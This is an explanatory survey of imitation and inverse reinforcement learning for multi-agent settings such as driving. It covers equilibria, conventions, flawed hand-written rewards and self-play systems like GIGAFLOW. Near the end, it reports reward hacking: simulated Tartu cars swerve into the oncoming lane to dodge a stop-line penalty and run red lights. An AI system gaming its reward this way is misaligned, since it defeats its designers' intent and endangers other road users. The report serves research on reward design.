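# Learning from demonstrations in multi-agent and social settings when the utility function is hard to specify

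## What demonstrations, utilities and games are

Learning from demonstrations is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of someone performing it, rather than from scores on its own attempts. Researchers also call it imitation learning or apprenticeship learning. An early system of this kind was ALVINN, a neural network from the late 1980s that learned to steer a van from examples of human driving.

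Many tasks that people find easier to show than to score involve several decision-makers, unlike steering a van along an empty road. A driver merging into traffic, a pedestrian in a crowd and a robot on a team all have to account for others who are making decisions at the same time, often with their own aims. This changes what there is to learn, and describing the change requires terms from reinforcement learning (training a program by trial and error on a numerical reward) and game theory.

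### Policies, rewards and demonstrations

An agent is anything that makes decisions, such as a person, a robot or a piece of software. At each step the agent is in some state, meaning the situation as described in the model, and chooses an action. A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. For example, a driver who always stops at red lights has a policy that assigns probability 1 to braking when the light is red.

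A utility function is a rule that assigns each outcome a number for how good it is for one agent. A learning program usually needs something finer-grained, a number for every step, and this step-by-step version is the reward function, $r(s,a)$. The program then looks for the policy with the highest expected total. Since some tasks have no natural end, researchers often multiply a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is the expected sum:

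$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

If someone can supply the right reward function, the remaining problem is a computation with a definite answer, though perhaps a very hard one. Often nobody can supply it. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an app that recommends routes to a population of drivers. The app's designer does not know what each driver privately values in a route, but does have records of the routes an earlier version of the app recommended.

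Such a record is a demonstration: a list of what an expert did, usually as pairs of situation and action,

$$D = \{(s_1, a_1), (s_2, a_2), \dots\}$$

with no score attached. "Expert" here is a term of art for the person, group or program whose behaviour the data record. In the routing example the expert is an old piece of software. The word carries no promise that the behaviour was flawless, although many theorems in the field assume that it was optimal or close to it.

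### Two cars at a narrow gap

The standard single-agent model allows only one agent to learn and treats any other agent as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, called this view solipsistic. The assumption of fixed behaviour is harmless for a car among parked cars but false in traffic, where other drivers also watch and adjust.

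Littman's alternative was the Markov game, in which several agents act in a shared, changing state. It consists of the agents, the states, the actions open to each agent, a rule for how the state changes in response to everyone's actions, and, for each agent $i$, a reward function $r_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$ that depends on the state and everyone's actions. With $n = 1$ the model reduces to the single-agent case.

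In a simple example of a game, two cars, A and B, approach a gap in the road that is wide enough for only one. Each driver chooses Go or Wait without seeing the other's choice. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | −10, −10 | 3, 2 |
| **A waits** | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

Getting through first is worth 3 and getting through second is worth 2. If both wait, nobody gets anywhere. If both go, they crash.

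What should A do? The table alone does not settle it. Let $q$ be the probability that B goes. Going then earns A an expected $3(1-q) - 10q$, waiting earns $2q$, and the two are equal at $q = 1/5$. So A should wait if the chance that B pulls out is above one in five, and should go if it is below. A rule of this kind, which picks an agent's best policy given everyone else's, is a best response. In the notation of Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*,

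$$\mathrm{BR}_i(\pi_{-i}) = \arg\max_{\pi_i'} V_i^{\pi_i', \pi_{-i}}$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of all agents except $i$. Fix those, and agent $i$ is back in an ordinary single-agent problem with an optimal solution. The difficulty is that the others are solving the same kind of problem, and their solutions depend on $i$.

### From "optimal" to "equilibrium"

Game theorists deal with this circularity by looking for policies that are best responses to each other. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*, introduced the idea for games with any number of players, and a Nash equilibrium is accordingly a set of policies from which no single agent gains by changing its own:

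$$\pi_i \in \mathrm{BR}_i(\pi_{-i}) \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) assumes that each participant acts independently, without collaborating or communicating with the others. Two strangers at a gap in the road fit this assumption fairly well.

The narrow-gap game has two pure equilibria, meaning equilibria in which each driver picks one action with certainty. In one, A goes and B waits. A earns 3 but would earn 0 by waiting, and B earns 2 but would earn −10 by going, so neither gains by switching. In the other, B goes and A waits, and the same reasoning holds because the game is symmetric.

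In a third equilibrium, both drivers randomise. If each goes with probability 1/5, the threshold above, the other does equally well by going or waiting and has no reason to change. An equilibrium is stable in this sense, but it need not be good for the drivers. Here they both wait in 64% of meetings and crash in 4%, and each averages 0.4, well below the 2 that a driver gets by always giving way to one who always goes.

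As Bergerault and colleagues explain, a single agent's policy is optimal if it maximises that agent's value, but with several agents and several reward functions there is no single quantity to maximise, so an equilibrium takes the place of an optimum. At the gap, A prefers the equilibrium in which A goes first, and B prefers the other. Both pure equilibria have a total payoff of 5, so a designer who knew every number in the table would still not know which car should go first.

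Real policies rarely satisfy the definition exactly, so researchers also use approximate equilibria, in which no agent could gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ by deviating. The Nash gap is the most that any agent could gain by deviating.

### Conventions

Drivers mostly get through narrow gaps without crashing because a convention, which is not part of the payoff table, determines which equilibrium they reach. A convention is one of several workable ways to coordinate, and it works because others follow it too.

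David Lewis gave the classic analysis of convention in 1969. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) presents it, a convention is a regularity in how people behave in a recurring situation. Everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers that everyone conform so long as nearly everyone does. There must also be an alternative regularity that people would have been just as ready to follow if the others were following it. Lewis also requires that people have roughly the same preferences over the possible outcomes, and that all of this is common knowledge (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on). The standard example is driving on the right in the United States.

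The narrow gap is a slightly less tidy case, because the drivers disagree about who should go first. Philosophers call this an impure coordination problem. The encyclopedia's example is a dropped telephone call, where each party would rather the other rang back, but would rather pay for the call than not talk at all. This mild conflict differs from the game of Chicken, where the player who backs down would much prefer that the other had backed down too. At the gap, the driver who waits wants the other car to go, because otherwise neither would move.

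Suppose that at narrow gaps the eastbound car goes first in one town and the westbound car goes first in another. Both customs are equilibria, and each works every time in its own town. If A, from the first town, is driving east and meets B, from the second, driving west, each believes that he has priority, so both go and each gets −10. If their home towns were swapped, each would believe that the other had priority, so both would wait and each would get 0. In both cases, each driver correctly follows the custom of the town where he learned to drive. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) defines two conventions $\pi$ and $\pi'$ as incompatible if $(\pi_i, \pi'_{-i})$, in which one agent follows $\pi$ and everyone else follows $\pi'$, is not an equilibrium.

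Lerer and Peysakhovich also showed that programs end up in the two-towns position without anyone arranging it. In their traffic game, ten agents move around a grid, earning +1 for reaching a goal and losing 5 for hitting another agent. They trained twenty separate groups from scratch on identical rewards. Some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. Agents did well among the partners they had trained with, and worse when the experimenters placed them with nine agents that drove on the other side. The reward function was the same in every run, so it did not determine which side of the road to use. That result does not depend on how closely the grid resembles real traffic.

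The number of rival conventions can be very large. In a second game from the same paper, a speaker uses any of 20 meaningless symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks is the goal. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to assign a different symbol to each landmark. They are all equally good, but each is useless with a partner who has settled on another.

Lewis required people following a convention to know that an alternative exists. The philosopher Tyler Burge objected that an isolated community could believe its language is the only possible one, and the language would still be conventional. This matters for anyone who hopes to write conventions down, because a driver who has only ever seen the eastbound car go first may regard that as simply how people drive and not think to mention it.

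Sometimes the convention relies on a signal. If a traffic light at the gap favours each direction half the time, drivers who obey it average 2.5 each, against 0.4 when they randomise separately. Neither gains by disobeying if the other obeys. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. It falls outside Nash's definition, which has the players act independently, because the light coordinates their choices. The routing app of Tang and colleagues serves the same purpose by giving each driver a private recommendation.

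### What a recording contains

One more concept connects games to data. The occupancy measure of a policy is how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. In the discounted version that Bergerault and colleagues use,

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \, \mathbb{P}(s_t = s)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

where $\pi$ covers all the agents at once, $a$ is their joint action, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the frequencies add up to one. Tang and colleagues, who work with tasks of a fixed length, take a plain average over the steps instead.

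Suppose that A and B meet at the gap every morning, that A happens to be nearer on 70% of mornings, and that both drivers let the nearer car through first. The occupancy measure has two entries above zero: 0.7 for "A nearer; A goes, B waits" and 0.3 for "B nearer; A waits, B goes". An agent's value is these frequencies multiplied by its rewards, added up, and scaled by the length of the task:

$$V_i^\pi = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r_i(s,a)$$

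The sum is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.7 a morning for A and 2.3 for B. With $\gamma = 0.9$, their values are 27 and 23.

A bystander could estimate the 0.7 and the 0.3 in the formula by counting, but he could not observe the 3s and 2s. He also couldn't learn how these two drivers get out of a standoff, because under this custom they never have one. If the model treated a standoff as a separate state, its occupancy would be zero.

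### Four responses

A designer who wants a program to drive through that gap, but cannot write down what the drivers care about, has broadly four options. The first is to write an approximate reward and train agents on it, typically by self-play, in which an agent practises with or against copies of itself. The second is to copy the demonstrated behaviour without using a reward. The simplest way to do this is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. The third is to use inverse reinforcement learning to infer from the recordings a reward function under which the experts' behaviour makes sense. The fourth is to write a simple reward for the parts that are easy to score, such as arriving and not crashing, and add a few demonstrations to settle the rest, such as who goes first.

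## Why the utility function is hard to write down

Three of these four responses rely on demonstrations, usually because nobody can write down a good enough utility function. A designer may know what matters but not how much, or may overlook something that matters. The payoffs may leave open which convention to follow, or several agents may want different things. Expert demonstrations help with some of these problems more than others.

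### The early argument

*Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (Russell, 1998) introduced the problem of inverse reinforcement learning. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Russell suggested that it could provide computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are difficult to specify directly. A biologist can list things that probably matter to a foraging bee, such as nectar and distance, without knowing how the bee weighs them against each other.

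In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) derived algorithms for inferring a reward function from behaviour, both to find out what a natural system is optimising and to acquire a skill by watching someone who has it. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) used driving to show why an engineer would infer a reward instead of writing one, since it may be difficult to write down exactly how to trade off the different things a driver wants. Most drivers can list their aims, such as arriving soon, hitting nothing and avoiding hard braking. They trade these aims off every day, but very few could say how many seconds of delay are worth one hard stop.

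Abbeel and Ng assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features,

$$r(s,a) = w_1 f_1(s,a) + w_2 f_2(s,a) + \dots + w_k f_k(s,a)$$

where each $f$ measures something like speed or distance to the next car, and only the weights $w$ are unknown. Their algorithm might never recover those weights, but Abbeel and Ng showed that the policy it produces performs close to the expert's, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) list, as a presupposition of this approach, that a reward function is the most succinct and transferable definition of a task. There is no contradiction in a definition being short and hard to write. With three features, the whole definition is three numbers, and the trouble is that nobody knows them. Someone still has to supply the list of features, though, and the method doesn't help with that.

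Helicopter aerobatics is the best-known case from robotics. In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) note that autonomous helicopter flight is a very hard control problem, yet human experts can reliably fly aerobatics at the edge of what the machine can do. To write a reward for such a manoeuvre by hand, a designer would have to describe what the helicopter should be doing at each moment, whereas a pilot can simply fly it. Abbeel and colleagues used demonstrations to teach their helicopters flips and rolls in place, loops, landings without engine power, and two manoeuvres that only exceptional human pilots can fly, called chaos and tic-tocs. They taught the chaos using only demonstrations of in-place flips.

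In an earlier project, *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) had a pilot fly first to help them find a model of the helicopter's dynamics and a reward function. The demonstration did not replace the reward function. Neither project had to deal with other agents reacting to the helicopter.

### Four difficulties

The trade-offs that Abbeel and Ng described are hard partly because they involve quantities in different units. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, tried to write a term for obeying the law and found that the penalties for breaking it include fines, hours lost to police and courts, and possibly prison time, with no obvious way to convert between them. They suggest expressing everything in money. A designer can look up some of the missing weights because others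 have already measured them. For example, governments put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, and the US Department of Transportation's figure in 2020 was $11.6 million per statistical life.

A designer cannot include a feature he has not thought of. If a reward function includes progress towards the destination but nothing about comfort, a car trained on it may accelerate and brake violently. Passengers can also be frightened when a driver brakes later than they would have, even if the car was never in danger, but few people would think to include this in a reward function. Song, Ren and colleagues (2018) point out in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that an agent can easily learn undesirable behaviour if its reward does not cover every important aspect of the task.

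Even a feature on the list can have the wrong formula. The obvious score for progress is the fraction of the route completed. A taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway would then average 0.5, the same as one that cancels half its trips but completes the rest. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the one that cancels.

Conventions raise a different problem because a utility function can leave them undecided even when every feature and weight is correct, as at the narrow gap. A designer who knows the local rule can write it into the function. In one of the studies that Knox and colleagues reviewed, Li and Czarnecki (2019) penalised a car for hesitating at a stop sign when it had the right of way. Aradi and colleagues (2018) rewarded keeping to the right-hand lane when it was free, which is the law in some US states but not everywhere.

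Terms like these go against the standard advice on reward design. Knox and colleagues quote Russell and Norvig's textbook, which recommends scoring what one wants to achieve and not how one thinks the agent should behave. This advice cannot settle conventions. Driving on the left and driving on the right achieve the same thing, so a reward has to prescribe behaviour to favour one over the other. Unwritten customs, such as how pedestrians make way for each other, are even harder to specify because there is no highway code to copy them from.

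Finally, there may be no single function to write. Song and colleagues observe that agents do not necessarily share a reward function and that their rewards may conflict. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes reward design for several agents as defining multiple, potentially opposing objectives. The extreme case is the zero-sum game, in which one player's reward is always the negative of the other's, so adding the two to get a single objective would give zero for every outcome.

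In less extreme cases, a designer can add up the agents' utilities with some weight on each. The weights in Abbeel and Ng's formula describe a driver's own preferences, such as how much the driver minds braking. Weighting one driver's delay against another's instead requires a decision about whose interests matter, which better measurement will not settle. Knox and colleagues list passengers, nearby pedestrians and cyclists, the manufacturer, regulators and local residents among those with a stake in one autonomous car, and they expect the right weights to vary by region. The agents also keep pursuing their own utilities whatever the designer chooses. Drivers using Tang and colleagues' routing app will ignore a recommendation that is good for the city if it is bad enough for them.

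### Nineteen studies of driving

Knox and colleagues also examined how well other researchers had designed reward functions for autonomous driving. They gathered 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to the task, including every one they could find from a leading robotics or machine-learning venue, and studied ten closely, mostly by writing to the authors. They then applied eight sanity checks to the reward functions. A reward function that fails any of the top four checks in the table is faulty, and one that fails any of the others needs a closer look.

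| Check | Sign of trouble | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Points for a way of driving instead of a result | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping, 2 more arguably |
| Preference order | A plainly worse drive scores higher than a better one | 7 of 9 scored a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | Driving still scores higher than staying parked at a crash rate people would reject | All 9 |
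| Learnable loopholes | Trained agents keep doing something unwanted that earns points | No catastrophic cases, one mild one |
| Missing attributes | No term for an outcome people care about | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Designers adjust the reward until the agent behaves | All 8 teams that described their process |
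| Incomplete description | The publication omits part of the problem, such as when an episode ends | 9 of 10 |

Reward shaping means adding points for behaviour that the designer expects to lead to good results. It is useful in driving because a safe arrival comes only at the end, and a learning program struggles to work out which of its thousands of earlier actions contributed to it. But shaping can also discourage good driving. Huegle and colleagues (2019) subtracted a little for every lane change, which would also discourage a car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room. Some methods of shaping provably leave the best policies unchanged. Of the ten studies that Knox and colleagues examined closely, eight used shaping and none discussed such a guarantee. Only Jaritz and colleagues (2018), who trained cars in a racing video game, discussed the harm shaping did. Their cars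 missed the best racing line because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

To test preference order, Knox and colleagues compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with one in which the car never leaves its parking space. Presumably everyone with a stake in the matter would rather it stayed parked. They could calculate both scores for nine of the ten studies, and in seven the crash scored higher. For example, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2017), who built the driving simulator CARLA, gave 1 point for each metre of progress and, in Knox and colleagues' account, took off 0.00002 for a collision that wrecks the car. A one-kilometre trip that ends in a crash halfway comes to about 501 points, and staying parked comes to 0. (The seven include the racing game, which Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge by real-world safety standards.)

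Knox and colleagues saw few loopholes that allowed reward hacking, in which an agent scores well in a way the designer did not intend; clearer cases come from driving agents trained by self-play. They suspect that trial and error had already removed the worst loopholes. All eight teams that described their design process had written a weighted sum and then adjusted its weights or terms until the trained agent drove to their satisfaction. A reward tuned like this may suit only the algorithm and length of training that its designers used. The process also shows that these researchers could recognise acceptable driving well before they could write a formula for it.

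The 19 research publications date from 2017 to 2020, so the counts do not describe how companies score their cars today. The counts are still good evidence that specialists tend to make mistakes when they write a driving reward by hand, and that simple arithmetic can reveal those mistakes.

### Working out the accepted crash rate

Two of the nine reward functions did rank a parked car above a crash. Knox and colleagues tested these further by asking how likely a crash would have to be before staying parked scored as well as driving. Isele and colleagues (2018) trained a car to cross intersections with a reward of +1 for getting across, −10 for a crash and −0.01 for every time step of 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues assume that a crossing takes 4 seconds, that a crash happens halfway, and that a car which refuses to move sits there until the 20-second limit. The totals are:

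- Arriving: $1 - 20 \times 0.01 = 0.8$
- Crashing: $-10 - 10 \times 0.01 = -10.1$
- Staying put: $-100 \times 0.01 = -1$

If the car crashes with probability $c$, driving scores $0.8(1-c) - 10.1c$ on average. Setting this equal to −1 gives the break-even crash rate:

$$c^* = \frac{0.8 - (-1)}{0.8 - (-10.1)} = \frac{1.8}{10.9} \approx 0.165$$

A car that crashed on 16% of its crossings would therefore score better than a car that stayed where it was. Since a crossing is only about 20 metres long, the break-even point is one collision every 0.11 kilometres. A crash penalty ten times the size of the prize is too lenient here, which is hard to see without this calculation. Part of the problem is the small time penalty, because a car that stays put loses a full point to it. If the parked car were exempt, the break-even rate would be 0.8/10.9, or about 7%. Lowering the rate to one crash in a million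 crossings by changing only the crash penalty would mean raising that penalty from 10 to about 1.8 million.

The reward function of Cai and colleagues (2019), whose crash penalty grows with the square of the car's speed, was the most cautious of the nine. It scores driving and parking equally when the car crashes on about 3.8% of 40-metre trips, or once every 1.02 kilometres. (Knox and colleagues print −515.71 as the total for a crash, but their formula gives about −2,342, and the break-even rate follows from the second figure.) To estimate a crash rate for drunk teenage drivers, Knox and colleagues took the rate of police-reported crashes among American drivers aged 16 and 17 and multiplied it by 37, a published estimate of the added risk from driving over the alcohol limit. Even the reward function of Cai and colleagues would favour driving over parking at 2,000 times that rate.

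The break-even rate is the crash rate above which a car would earn more reward by staying parked. It does not imply that the trained cars crashed that often. An agent that maximises the reward of Isele and colleagues will still avoid a collision if doing so loses it fewer than ten points.

### From "hard to write" to "use demonstrations"

If a good utility function is hard to write, a designer needs some other source of information. Demonstrations are a good source only if the experts behave well and their behaviour shows what a correct reward function would have contained.

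The assumption in Parr's lecture *Learning From Observing Behavior* (2024) that experts are close to optimal is reasonable for a champion helicopter pilot. It is more doubtful for traffic, where the available experts are ordinary motorists, including the teenagers in Knox and colleagues' comparison. Abbeel and Ng also measure the learner against the expert, guaranteeing that it ends up about as good as the person it watched. With several agents, someone has to specify for whom the behaviour is good. A driver who always pushes through the gap first does well by his own utility function, and a program trained on recordings of his driving will learn to push through too.

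Behaviour does not fully reveal the reward, because a given policy is generally optimal for more than one reward function. Ng and Russell characterised the whole set of these functions. Suppose that a careful driver crosses an intersection only when the chance of a crash is below one in ten million. Under the scoring of Isele and colleagues, crossing then beats staying put whether the penalty for a crash is 10 points or 1.8 million, so we cannot distinguish between these penalties from the crossing alone. Knowing how long he waited for a gap would narrow the range, and methods for recovering weights from behaviour depend on such evidence.

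How much a designer can learn from a recording also depends on why the utility function is hard to write down. Recordings are most useful for conventions, because a few mornings of watching the gap will show who goes first, which the payoff table could not. They can also capture a feature the designer forgot, such as braking early enough to reassure passengers, provided that the expert cared about it and the recording includes whatever the expert was responding to. They are least useful where interests conflict, because they show the arrangement the drivers reached but not what each driver would have preferred or whether the arrangement was fair.

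Even so, a bad written reward function can be tested and corrected. Checking Isele and colleagues' reward took three sums and no training, and a larger penalty would fix it. Learned rewards are harder to inspect. Knox and colleagues see no apparent way to evaluate one without already knowing the true utility function, although their checks would catch some faults. Writing down a reward function is hardly a problem in some fields. Parr, for instance, doubts that learning from observed behaviour makes sense in finance, where costs and rewards are grounded in real things.

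The reply works best for faults that everyone can recognise. Nearly everyone agrees that a parked car is better than a crashed one, so that comparison makes a usable test. People agree much less on whether the eastbound car should go first, or on how many seconds of one driver's time are worth a second of another's. A correction can also create a new problem, because if the crash penalty is large and the car still drives badly, a learning program may correctly learn that it should never move. Knox and colleagues propose either starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves, or beginning training from a policy that already drives reasonably well. Such a policy could come from demonstrations.

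## The case for writing a reward anyway and training by self-play

A designer can accept that hand-written rewards are usually faulty and still prefer them to demonstrations, because demonstrations can leave out the situations that matter most. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) points out that logged miles consist mostly of lane following, gentle curves and routine stops. Dense highway merges, aggressive cut-ins and near misses with pedestrians are better tests of whether a car is fit for the road, but they are rare in the logs. A larger fleet would record more of them, but only slowly.

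Human drivers also seldom get into trouble, so their recordings show little about how to recover from it. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* that more recordings alone would not fix this. A program that practises in a simulator makes its own mistakes and learns their consequences.

Self-play can supply far more driving data than recorded demonstrations. The training set of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a standard collection of recorded traffic, holds about 52 days of driving, counting only the car that carried the sensors. GIGAFLOW, the best-known self-play system for driving, simulated 9,500 years of driving in under ten days, counting every simulated road user. If its reward has a bad weight, the designers can change it and train again.

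### How self-play works

A simulated car needs other road users to practise with. Recorded cars don't react to it, and scripted ones react only in the ways their programmers foresaw. In self-play, the other road users are copies of the learner:

1. The program starts with a policy that acts more or less at random.
2. The simulator places many copies of this policy in a shared world and gives each its own destination.
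3. Each copy observes its surroundings, acts and collects its own reward.
4. A learning algorithm compares how each action turned out with how well the agent could have expected to do from that state. It makes actions that beat the expectation more likely and the others less likely.
5. The updated policy replaces the old one in every copy, and the cycle repeats.

The comparison in step 4 produces a number called the advantage. In its simplest form it is

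$$\hat{A}_t = \hat{R}_t - V(s_t)$$

where $\hat{R}_t$ is the discounted reward that followed the action and $V(s_t)$ is a second network's estimate of what would normally follow from that state. Since every copy improves at once, the traffic becomes more skilled as the learner does, and practice gets harder without anyone designing harder exercises.

### Why a bare score is enough in chess

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, note that in zero-sum games self-play can produce strong play from a reward as sparse as +1 for a win. The reason is easiest to see with two players. Let $u(x,y)$ be A's payoff when A follows policy $x$ and B follows $y$, so that B's payoff is $-u(x,y)$. Suppose that one training run reaches the equilibrium $(x,y)$ and another reaches $(x',y')$. In an equilibrium A cannot raise $u$ alone and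 B cannot lower it alone, so

$$u(x,y) \le u(x,y') \le u(x',y') \le u(x',y) \le u(x,y)$$

The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all four payoffs are equal. A can take its policy from the first run, meet an opponent from the second, and lose nothing. Nor can any other opponent push A below that payoff. (Self-play does not always reach an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, a simple learner can go round in circles, always beating its own last move.)

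This reasoning fails at the narrow gap, because drivers from two different training runs can clash just as drivers from the two towns did. Cornelisse and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded only for arriving safely may learn to drive in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road. Designers who rely on self-play therefore add reward terms for the conventions they know about.

### GIGAFLOW

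Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, built GIGAFLOW at Apple and used no human driving data to train its policy. Their reward has nine terms:

| Term | What earns or costs points | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reaching a waypoint or the destination | +1 |
| Collision | Hitting a vehicle or pedestrian | −(0 to 3), and −0.1 more per m/s of speed |
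| Road edge | Leaving the road | −(0 to 3) |
| Red light | Crossing a stop line at red | −(0 to 1) |
| Comfort | Exceeding limits on acceleration or jerk | −(0 to 0.1) per limit, each time step |
| Lane | Facing along the lane and keeping near its centre, or failing to | Small bonuses and penalties |
| Speed | Moving along the lane faster than 2.5 m/s | +0.0025 per second |
| Reversing | Driving backwards | At most −0.0075 per second |
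| Time | Each second not spent standing still | −0.000025 |

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call this reward minimalistic. Cornelisse and colleagues count nine individually tuned terms in it and call the approach brittle and labour-intensive. The list of terms is short, but the lane and speed terms are the kind of shaping that Knox and colleagues warned about.

The reward also looks lenient by Knox and colleagues' crash test. At the most cautious setting, the penalty for a crash at 10 m/s is 3 + 1 = 4 points. Suppose a car makes a short trip to a single goal and either arrives or crashes on the way. If the crash probability is $c$ and we ignore the small terms and discounting, driving scores $(1-c) - 4c$ and staying parked scores about 0. Driving therefore scores higher as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in five ($c < 0.2$). Yet in simulation the trained cars averaged more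 than 3 million kilometres between incidents. A skilled driver can nearly always arrive without crashing, so even a modest penalty is enough reason to avoid a crash. This is good evidence that a crude weight need not do much harm, at least where practice can remove most of the trade-off between arriving and avoiding crashes.

The variety of drivers also matters. GIGAFLOW draws most of the reward weights at random for each agent in each episode. Each agent receives only its own weights, so the policy must cope with drivers whose intentions it cannot see. Some agents drive cautiously, others are likely to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. Their sizes range from a pedestrian's footprint to a large vehicle. Up to 5% of agents occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason.

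A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres and costs less than $8,000, at the researchers' figure of under $5 per million kilometres. Even in simulation, most driving is routine, so the training algorithm discards the roughly 80% of experience whose advantage is close to zero. In one test, an obstruction forces several lanes of cars to merge into one. After 3 million kilometres of training, cars in the far lane still failed to merge reliably, but after 90 million all of them succeeded.

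Sometimes the designers changed the simulated world instead of the reward. With GIGAFLOW's discount factor of 0.999 per 0.3-second step, a one-minute wait reduces the value of all later rewards by about 18%, which could make running a red light worthwhile. The researchers kept red lights to ten seconds or less during training, which limited the reduction to about 3%, and report that the cars also waited at longer lights in later tests.

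Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested a single policy on three outside benchmarks without further training:

- On three sets of routes in the CARLA simulator, it scored 93, 99 and 92 out of 100. The best earlier scores were 90, 94 and 83.
- On nuPlan, which starts from recorded scenes in four cities, it scored 93.8 against 92.2.
- On Waymax, which uses Waymo's recordings, it collided in 0.43% of scenarios, against 4.59% for a policy trained by behaviour cloning. After watching all 187 collisions, the researchers judged five to be avoidable and their policy's fault.

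These results are strong, but few of the other drivers in the tests behaved like people. In nuPlan and Waymax, the other cars started from recorded positions and then followed a simple formula for keeping their distance. The 3 million kilometres were driven among copies of the same policy, all set to drive safely. GIGAFLOW scored 0.62 on a test of how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded human traffic, compared with 0.66 for the best imitation-based entry and 0.50 for a policy that never moves. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that reward-maximising policies may be unable to coordinate safely with humans, and none of these benchmarks rules that out.

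GIGAFLOW handled cities that drive on the left as well as cities that drive on the right, but someone had already written down which side to use. Its maps give the direction of every lane, and its reward favours following that direction. The agents that Lerer and Peysakhovich trained had to settle on a side for themselves.

### A second attempt, in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar approach with the aim of eventually putting a car on the streets of Tartu, Estonia. They trained on a detailed map of the city with 436 kilometres of lanes. Their reward gives points for:

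- reaching a waypoint (+0.25)
- staying near the centre of the lane
- facing along the lane
- moving at 2.5 m/s or more

It takes points away for:

- hitting another vehicle
- hitting the road border
- crossing a stop line at a red light
- accelerating or braking too hard

As in GIGAFLOW, most weights vary at random from driver to driver. Sisask and colleagues trained two neural networks, one with a Deep Sets design resembling GIGAFLOW's and one Transformer. The CARLA driving score combines how much of the route a car completes with a penalty for infractions:

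| CARLA routes | Tartu, Deep Sets | Tartu, Transformer | GIGAFLOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 testing routes | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| LAV | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| Longest6 | 18 | 23 | 92 |

The Transformer collided with vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as GIGAFLOW. Much of its shortfall came from breaking traffic rules, so the researchers inspected 110 of its red-light violations by hand. In about 84%, the light turned red after the car had crossed the stop line. The cars had learned a slightly different rule in training, where the reward penalises a car only for touching the stop line while the light is red. CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but has not fully entered the intersection when the light changes.

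The other 16% were reward hacking. In the training simulator, a stop line spans only the lane that enters the intersection, so some cars swerved into the oncoming lane, went around the line and ran the red light without a penalty. Like the faults that Knox and colleagues found, this one is obvious once someone has seen it. Sisask and colleagues propose a further penalty for driving through the intersection on red.

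Stop-sign violations are harder to fix. The Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, so the researchers treated them all as yield signs and did not penalize driving past them. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations they reviewed, the car had no one to yield to. In 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. A penalty for not stopping would work for true stop signs, but Sisask and colleagues have not found a general algorithm for deciding whether a car has yielded, so they cannot yet write a reward term for yielding.

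They also staged 63 meetings between a car on a main road and one waiting to join from a side road, with the same policy driving both. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases, even though it had priority. Hiding the stop lines from the cars changed the outcome in only one case. The copies had learned to coordinate with each other almost independently of the local rule, whereas a Tartu driver on the side road would expect the car on the main road to keep going.

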